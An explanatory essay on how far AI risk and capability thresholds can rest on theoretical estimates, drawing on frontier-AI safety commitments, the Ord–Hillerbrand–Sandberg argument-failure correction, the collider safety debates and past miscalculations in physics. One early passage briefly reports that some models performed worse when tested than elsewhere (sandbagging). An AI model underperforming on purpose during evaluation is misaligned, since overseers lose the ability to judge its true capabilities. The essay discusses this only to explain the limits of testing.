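# How reliable are theory-derived estimates of AI capability and risk thresholds?

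## What is a theory-derived estimate?

A theory-derived estimate is a number reached by reasoning from a general theory or model, with few or no direct observations of the quantity itself. For example, physicists cannot put a thermometer at the centre of the Sun, so they calculate its temperature from the Sun's mass, its brightness and the behaviour of hot gas. AI researchers use such estimates mostly for things that have not happened yet, such as how much computing power a human-level AI would need, how well a model would have to predict text before it acquired dangerous abilities, and how much damage criminals would do with a model once a company released it. Some of these estimates help to set thresholds, which are values beyond which a developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop.

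### Why calculate a limit at all?

People have to agree on a limit for a dangerous technology before anything crosses it. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed voluntary commitments. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to name the thresholds at which severe risks from its models would become intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work out shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

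A company can't find such a limit by waiting for the harm to occur, because the promise is meant to prevent that harm. The signatories could otherwise base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or other factors, as long as someone could check whether a model had crossed them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, judge that companies have since set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so the promised explanations are still limited.

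The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose rules that fail or do damage, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The evidence is now robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security, while for risks that depend on future abilities it consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

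Testing the models only partly fills this gap. To check whether a model could help make a weapon, evaluators may have to prompt it to do part of the work. In experiments, some models have performed worse when tested than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Good scores on standard tests also don't reliably predict how a system behaves once people use it, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Even a perfect test would show only what a model can do, so someone would still have to reason from that ability to the harm it could cause.

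### The quantities involved

Training a modern language model means adjusting the very large set of numbers that make it up. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2025. Because these totals are so large, people compare runs by order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

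Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. Prediction loss scores how badly it does this on average. For each piece of text, take the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and average over all $N$ pieces:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

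A model that always gave the true next piece a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it improved to one in two, the loss would fall to about 0.69. This loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Some researchers hope to use it as a warning sign for dangerous abilities.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks and receives rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. This can make a model much more useful without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a figure for pretraining alone describes only part of the finished model.

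Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which that compute falls each year, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gains.

Other measures describe what the finished model can do. A capabilities index combines results from many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one called the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the best systems had a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 25 minutes at 80%.

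### From derivation to measurement

Estimates differ in how much they rely on observation. Pure derivation uses none, because the result follows from premises alone, as in a mathematical proof that a network of a certain size cannot carry out a certain computation. A model with some measured inputs relies on observation a little more. An analyst writes down how a harm would come about, fills in the quantities that somebody has counted, and assumes the rest. Extrapolation is next, and continues a measured trend past the last data point. Expert judgement follows, though its place is debatable because a forecaster may have seen hundreds of comparable cases or none. In one pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters",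 who are skilled generalists. Direct measurement, such as a test score or a count of the operations in a finished training run, relies most on observation.

The label "theory-derived" fits the derivations and the models with measured inputs. An extrapolation deserves it too once it runs far beyond its data.

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that every number in policy advice should carry a "pedigree", an assessment of where the number came from. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) explains how the grading works. Assessors mark the number on several five-point scales. The scale for empirical basis runs from "large sample direct measurement" down to "crude speculation". Other scales cover the rigour of the method, whether anyone has checked the result against an independent measurement, and how close a stand-in measure is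 to the real quantity (tree rings, for example, for the temperature in the year 1300). Separate marks are particularly useful for AI because developers can count training compute quite precisely, but it is a distant stand-in for danger.

Saltelli and colleagues retell a Dutch case that shows how a single figure can hide the assumptions behind it. A ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical association between the two were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, against a national total of about 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation. The ones that most influenced the answer tended to have the weakest pedigree, and the most troublesome were built into numbers that the institute had borrowed from other disciplines.

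Most AI estimates mix several points on the scale. For example, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much the world's effective compute would grow over ten years if recent trends held.

| Step | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips do more computation per dollar | 1.5× a year | Measured over six decades |
| Spending on chips grows | 2.5× a year | Measured over about one decade |
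| Better methods need less compute | 3× a year | Measured on particular tasks, such as image recognition |
| Multiply the three | 11.25× a year | Model: the gains compound without getting in each other's way |
| Round down | 10× a year | Judgement, on the cautious side |
| Continue for ten years | 10<sup>10</sup> | Extrapolation |

Growth by a factor of ten billion would mean that, for each copy of an AI running today, the world could run more copies than there are people. The inputs are credible measurements, but nobody has observed the output, which is very sensitive to them. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that puts algorithmic progress at 6× a year. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly growth factor, which multiplies the final answer by about a thousand over ten years. Even rounding 11.25 down to 10 lowers the answer by a factor of about three over the same period.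 Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds, and that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

### Capability, risk and proxy thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates the limits that can be attached to an estimate by what each limit measures.

A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers cannot check a new design against this limit by testing alone and have to calculate its failure probability. Where to set such a limit is partly a moral choice, and it varies by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues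 cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safeguards or limits apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI companies' safety frameworks use this approach most. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a "High" level for hacking, which a model reached if it could automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A proxy threshold is a limit on something easy to measure that stands in for capability or risk. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of compute.

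Companies do not always keep to these categories. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the name "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for hacking sounded like a capability threshold but took effect only if the model's help led to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's.

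To turn a limit on harm into a limit on ability, analysts need a risk model, which describes how an AI's abilities lead to harm. Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold of $100 million a year in extra expected damage from an AI that helps criminals break into companies. Expected damage is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. With 1,000 attempts a year and $10 million in damage per success, the AI can raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point without exceeding the threshold, because 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million is $100 million. Evaluators then look for the test score that corresponds to that increase in the chance of success, and that score is the capability threshold. If the regulator wants a signal before training begins, analysts can estimate how much compute models have needed to reach that score and use the estimate as a proxy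 threshold.

The arithmetic here is simple, and the result depends entirely on the invented figures. If the old success rate was 5% and the AI also brings in new criminals, doubling attempts to 2,000, the extra attempts add $500 million, five times the limit, even if no one's chance of success improves. Inferring success against real companies from a test score is even less reliable. Each further inference adds its own error, which is why Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as fit only for an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny.

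The calculation also includes safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs each capability threshold with a measurable target for safeguards, so that the two together keep risk below the level the developer has agreed to tolerate. A more capable model then needs stronger safeguards to stay within the same limit.

In principle, then, a company could skip the translation, estimate the risk of each new model directly and release the model if the estimate was low enough. Other industries often work this way. Measuring risk in common units such as deaths or dollars would let a company be equally strict about hacking and biological weapons. Fixing a limit in advance would also make it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk turned up was acceptable.

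Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise against it for now. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Their main reason is that there have been few AI incidents to learn from, so risk estimates draw on modelling and expert judgement, whereas evaluators can test capabilities with much less uncertainty. They also worry that a firm whose release depends on a low estimate will find a way to produce one. So a risk estimate should inform the decision without settling it, and a company may leave a capability threshold unchanged despite an alarming estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This also makes it possible for a company to dismiss an estimate because it is inconvenient. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify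 the estimates, or make companies bring in outside assessors.

Their recommendation moves the theoretical estimate to an earlier stage, where it still matters. If the risk model is wrong, a capability threshold derived from it will be wrong too, however carefully evaluators test against it. Ignoring the risk model can also make thresholds stricter than they need to be. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was.

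Two years later, Anterola and colleagues tested the approach on hacking and biological weapons. They again held that the result should guide thresholds, and that release decisions should be left to a wider review. For hacking, they could base total damage on outside estimates, but they had to rely largely on their own assumptions for the success rates and the effect of release conditions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

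## What does a calculated probability leave out?

When a company calculates that the expected harm from a new model is below the limit, the figure does not include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much this omission matters for disasters that are very unlikely but enormous, such as an asteroid impact or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth.

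### The chance that the argument fails

Suppose experts study a possible catastrophe and calculate a probability of one in a billion. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the experts' argument is sound. They have calculated $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Anyone who has to act on the result needs $P(X)$, the probability of the catastrophe whether or not the experts have made a mistake. The rules of probability connect the two, with $\neg A$ standing for argument failure, the case in which the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong:

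$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe even if it is flawed. The case where the argument is flawed then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the probability of catastrophe. The case where it is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

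The experts' own number has almost no effect on this total. If they refined their work and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Only a lower chance of a flaw, or of disaster given a flaw, could reduce it. Similarly, a claim that something is impossible sets $P(X \mid A)$ to zero and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The blogger Scott Alexander later made the same point in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), which distinguishes the confidence calculated within a model from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in the model.

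### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split an argument into three parts. A theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's account of gravity. A model applies the theory to one case. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer adds the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and decides whether the other planets matter. The calculation then turns the model into a number. The theory and the model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose, which Ord and colleagues call "adequate". With $T$ for an adequate theory, $M$ for an adequate model and $C$ for a correct calculation:

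$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

If an analyst were 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model and 99.9% sure of the calculation, the argument would have about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Most of the 1.2% chance that it is unsound would come from the model.

Errors have occurred in practice in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's age lacked radioactive heating, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left an important reaction out of their model, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two teams' software used different units. Risk analysts more often use a two-way distinction, between uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its inputs. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it doesn't account for a wrong background theory or an unnoticed mistake.

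How often do such flaws occur? Nobody has good statistics for risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues looked at other fields. Biomedical journals formally retract about 0.006% of the papers they publish. One team estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of the doses that staff give are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. (The legal scholar Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives this last figure as one in ten articles, which rather supports the point.)

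These rates are rough guides at best. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher than 1%. But physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion. Ord and colleagues consider about 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in each simple calculation, but an optimistic one for a whole argument.

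### The collider calculations

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Physicists thought this very unlikely, but they did not understand the forces between quarks well enough to rule it out from theory alone.

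In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) relied instead on evidence from cosmic rays, an argument Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983 against a different accelerator disaster. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and many have far more energy than any accelerator can supply. They have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The review also used evidence from collisions in interstellar space.

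Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in the Moon argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, any strangelet it produces moves at nearly the speed of light and would almost certainly break up before coming to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly and survive. The Moon's survival is therefore little evidence of whether slow strangelets are dangerous.

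Dar and colleagues used the rare cases where two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on as a natural version of a collider. They estimated how often heavy nuclei such as lead collide this way in our galaxy. A slow strangelet from such a collision would come to rest in interstellar gas, some of which would later form stars. It would then convert the star containing it to strange matter, releasing more energy than a supernova. Astronomers record at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they could hardly have missed unfamiliar explosions that added another 50% to that number. The chance of making a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10<sup>-19</sup> per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so they put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

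Ord and colleagues count roughly 30 steps in this derivation. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The flaw term would then exceed the calculated bound unless the chance of disaster given a flaw were below about one in 1.5 million. However, Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, so the bound would have held despite many possible errors. For a later experiment, they estimated that counting collisions between iron nuclei, which are much more common in cosmic rays than lead, would improve the safety margin by a factor of about 100 billion.

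People also misread the finished number. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that a risk as high as their bound, two in a billion a year, would make the Earth's destruction more likely than not over that period. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent also multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. In their revised version, as Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, they also accepted that strangelets with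 particular unfortunate properties could invalidate all the bounds based on observation.

All these figures are upper bounds, so they are compatible with a true risk of zero, which Kent thought correct if current theory is right. Kent's paper contained an error too, a bound misstated by a factor of two, which Kent corrected in 2015.

#### The survivors' view

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a different gap in arguments from survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Even if most planets were destroyed early, people on a surviving one would look back on billions of years of survival. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

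They looked for evidence without this bias. Some came from other planets and old stars, whose destruction people on Earth would have survived to see. That evidence does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and kill observers the moment they could see it. For vacuum decay they used the Earth's age. If such collapses were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they inferred, with 99.9% confidence, that natural catastrophes strike a given planet less than about once in a billion years. Busza and colleagues had estimated that accelerators would trigger such events at least 1,000 times less often than nature does, so the yearly risk from accelerators came out below 10<sup>-12</sup>.

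Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a flaw that went unnoticed in a real safety argument while RHIC ran for five years. They somewhat overstate how much it weakens the argument, because Dar and colleagues had relied on distant stars, and astronomers would still be here to see those explode.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, also challenged the correction. He argued that if catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving the next billion years does not depend on when it formed, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's late formation. The inference works only for a catastrophe that could wipe out a region before its planets existed. An asteroid could not do this, and a strangelet is unlikely to have lingered nearby until the planets formed. Tegmark and Bostrom credit Kent with spotting loopholes in an earlier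 draft, and the extended version of their paper applies the inference only to vacuum decay, where it is much more plausible. But it keeps the factor of 1,000, although Kent had separately objected that the factor was only ten on the most cautious assumptions.

#### Stacked arguments

The worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was that it might make tiny black holes. Johnson describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space had extra dimensions. In 2003, a CERN group replied that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. A year later, a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation expressed doubts.

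Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore built a case that did not depend on evaporation. It has three layers:

- Several independent lines of theory imply that tiny black holes decay almost instantly.
- If they did not decay, most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have lasted for billions of years. A dangerous black hole would have to be stable and also lose its charge, and the quantum process that removes the charge is closely related to the one that causes decay.
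- If black holes were nevertheless stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. Above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, and astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left.

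White dwarfs also avoid the survivor problem, because one could vanish without harming anyone on Earth. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues regard this as the right way to build a safety argument, since each layer matters only if the one before it fails. If the layers were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that all three failed would be one in a billion. But they are not fully independent. The same two physicists wrote all three, and Kent had already warned that evidence from observation also relies on theory, so a single wrong idea could undermine several layers. The argument is also limited in scope, and Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, had to repeat the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven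 times the LHC's energy.

To judge whether the LHC's remaining risk could be acceptable, Ord and colleagues imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would have to be below 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

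Johnson gives another reason to worry about the flaw rate. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from CERN's theory division, and one of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". CERN also told its officials to describe the probability as zero. The group may well have been right, but reviewers who all want the same answer are less likely to find mistakes in an argument. AI companies that assess their own models have the same problem.

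### Small estimates and large ones

The chance that an argument is flawed affects small and large estimates very differently. The true probability is at least $P(X \mid A)\,P(A)$ and at most that plus the probability of a flaw. These limits give the ranges below.

| Calculated probability | Chance of a flaw | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About one in a billion | About 1 in 1,000 |
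| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% | 10.09% |
| One in a billion | 1 in 2 | One in two billion | About 50% |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 5% | 55% |

Suppose an AI company calculates a one in ten million chance that releasing a model would lead to a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher. A 1% chance of a flaw would be generous to the company, because AI risk models have far less evidence behind them than particle physics. To justify calling the risk negligible, the company would have to show that its argument is extremely reliable, or that a mistake in it would do little harm.

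That standard is hard to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI that might help hackers. This part has seven components, all of which must hold, so an assessor would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. That would still leave a 5% chance of a flaw, and if a flaw carried a 1% chance of disaster, the risk would be at least 1 in 2,000. Several different arguments for the same claim might do better, as they did for the LHC.

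Some risk limits are probably too low for any single calculation to show that they are met. Kent compared the collider bounds with British rules for radioactive waste and concluded that a consistent policy would keep the yearly risk of killing everyone well below 10<sup>-15</sup>. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could show that a risk meets that limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below one in a trillion.

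The possibility that an argument is flawed gives no general reason to raise a risk estimate of 10%. Ord and colleagues remark that correcting for it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That presumes a reliable argument, however, and estimates of AI catastrophe are much shakier. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, moved one four-step estimate from about 6% up to 10% and down to 0.4% by changing the number of steps and how they relate. If the argument behind a 10% estimate has a one in two chance of being flawed, the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

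Still, to bring the 10% estimate below 1%, someone must be more than 90% sure that the argument is wrong, and also think that catastrophe is very unlikely if the argument is wrong. Doubt about an argument is enough to undermine an estimate of one in a billion, but it weakens an estimate of 10% much less.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic might say that, on this reasoning, people should never drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. This reply depends heavily on judging which mechanisms are plausible. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post about other high-stakes arguments, objects to assigning a 1% chance to an unlikely claim without new evidence for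 it, because people can always think up more such claims. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry about AI and dismisses it because the probabilities people claim there are "very far from tiny". That is true, but the dispute then becomes whether those probabilities are reliable.

Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take a reported probability of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

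People can know some small probabilities precisely, as lottery operators do. But lottery operators can check the odds against a long record of draws, and nobody has such a record for the end of the world.

A more serious difficulty is that extra uncertainty might lower the probability instead of raising it. Ord and colleagues accept that this can happen with ordinary risks. But when the calculated probability is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher, so uncertainty raises it. By the same reasoning, uncertainty lowers a probability close to 100%.

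A critic can accept all this and still think the correction is tiny, because the chance of disaster may be close to zero even if the argument is flawed. For example, a flawed proof that 97 is prime gives no reason to doubt that it is. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to use, and they put the burden on whoever wants to run the experiment.

The collider record slightly supports the critic. Physicists found the gap in the Moon argument in 1999, after 2001 they dropped the claim that no collider could make black holes, and in 2005 they learned of the survivor problem. Each time they found other grounds for the same conclusion. Three cases can't establish that the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%, but they suggest that when a safety argument has a flaw, the activity is often safe anyway. Physicists could rely on well-tested theories and evidence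 from old stars, though, and a company whose safety argument for a highly capable AI turned out to be wrong would have much less to fall back on.

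## How wrong have careful calculations been in physics and engineering?

Nobody can say how accurate the collider calculations were, because we would expect no disaster whether the risk was zero or one in a billion. In other parts of physics and engineering, an experiment or an accident eventually showed the true answer. Some careful calculations were off by a factor of two, others by a factor of a thousand, and a few were right to many decimal places.

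### The age of the Earth

Lord Kelvin, a leading British physicist of the nineteenth century, calculated the age of the Earth from its heat. Rock gets hotter with depth, so the planet must be losing heat. Kelvin supposed that it began as a uniformly hot ball and cooled as a solid stone does, by conduction alone. The temperature near the surface would at first rise very steeply with depth, then more gently as the ages passed, so today's slope gives the age:

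$$t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

$T_0$ is the starting temperature, $G$ is how fast the temperature now rises with depth, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. A starting temperature of about 3,900 °C and a rise of about 37 °C per kilometre give an age for the Earth of just under 100 million years. Kelvin was unsure of these inputs, so in 1862 he gave a range of 20 to 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed it to 20 to 40 million. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, so the upper end of his first range was too low by a factor of 11, and the upper end of his later range by a factor of more than 100.

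Kelvin's larger mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior does not flow. Ord and colleagues blame the missing radioactive heating, but adding radioactivity to Kelvin's solid ball barely changes his answer, because in 100 million years only heat from roughly the outermost 100 kilometres has time to escape. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, challenged the assumption with physics that both men already knew. He pointed out that if the deep interior carried heat upwards better than the crust does, for example by flowing slowly, the temperature gradient near the surface would stay steep for billions of years.

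### The critical mass of uranium

A lump of uranium-235 explodes only if it is large enough for neutrons to split more atoms before they escape through its surface. The smallest mass that meets this condition is called the critical mass. In a March 1940 memorandum for the British government, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated it at about 600 grams. The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is actually about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times their estimate.

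They had no measurements of how fast neutrons behave in pure uranium-235, so they inferred from theory that almost every collision would split an atom, and they assumed a collision rate to match. The critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels between collisions, and the mass grows with the cube of the radius, so an error of a factor of two in that distance changes the mass by a factor of eight. By the summer of 1941, a British committee with some early measurements estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, which is roughly right for a sphere inside a heavy casing that reflects neutrons.

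Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, erred in the opposite direction. On the evening of the Hiroshima bombing, while he was a prisoner in England, British intelligence secretly recorded him telling a colleague that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium. A large explosion takes about 10<sup>24</sup> fissions, which is 80 doublings starting from one neutron. He pictured a neutron wandering at random through 80 collisions, about 6 centimetres apart, and concluded that a uranium sphere needed a radius of 54 centimetres to contain it. This condition was much too strict, because most neutrons can escape as long as those that remain keep multiplying. He also made an arithmetic error, since a sphere of that size would weigh more than ten tons rather than one.

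About a week later, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a proper theory with a far smaller critical mass. Historians still disagree about what he had believed during the war, and a German army report from early 1942 had already given a range of 10 to 100 kilograms. The British error was probably more influential, because it made a bomb look cheap and Britain started a serious programme based on a figure that was far too low.

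### The Castle bomb tests

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the designers' best guess as 6 megatons (the energy of six million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at five to six megatons, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives 6 as the most that the designers expected. The yield was well above the predicted range in all three accounts.

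The fuel combined heavy hydrogen with lithium. About 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and almost all the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers treated the lithium-7 as inert, but a fast enough neutron splits it too, producing tritium and leaving a neutron that can react again. The bomb therefore had far more fusion fuel than they had counted. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the energy to lithium-7, but Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission in the bomb's uranium casing. Lithium-7 contributed to that fission indirectly, through the extra fast neutrons that fusion released.

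Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Everyone involved knew that mistakes would be dangerous, and the designers understood nuclear reactions as well as anyone alive.

Koon, another bomb in the same test series, yielded less than predicted. According to the website Sonicbomb, its designers expected 1 megaton and got 110 kilotons, about a ninth as much. Neutrons from the first stage reportedly heated the second stage too early, so that it compressed badly. The designers had left this effect out of their prediction, just as they had left out the reaction that raised Bravo's yield. Multiplying the Koon prediction by 2.5 to correct for the Bravo error would have made it even less accurate.

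### Calculated accident rates

An estimated accident rate is harder to check than an estimated bomb yield because the actual rate takes many years or many flights to measure. There is now enough history to check two well-known American estimates of accident rates.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team listed the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often each pump, valve and operator would fail, and combined these estimates. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review panel reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the stated margins of error were much too narrow. In March 1979 a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

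That accident doesn't show that the figure was wrong. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 would give about a one in five chance of at least one melted core by now. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, over which the study's rate implies one melted core. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores in three accidents, and counting smaller and earlier accidents would raise the total. If the study's rate were right, three or more accidents would happen by luck about 8% of the time. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never examined. The calculated rate was therefore probably too low, but perhaps only by a factor of three to five.

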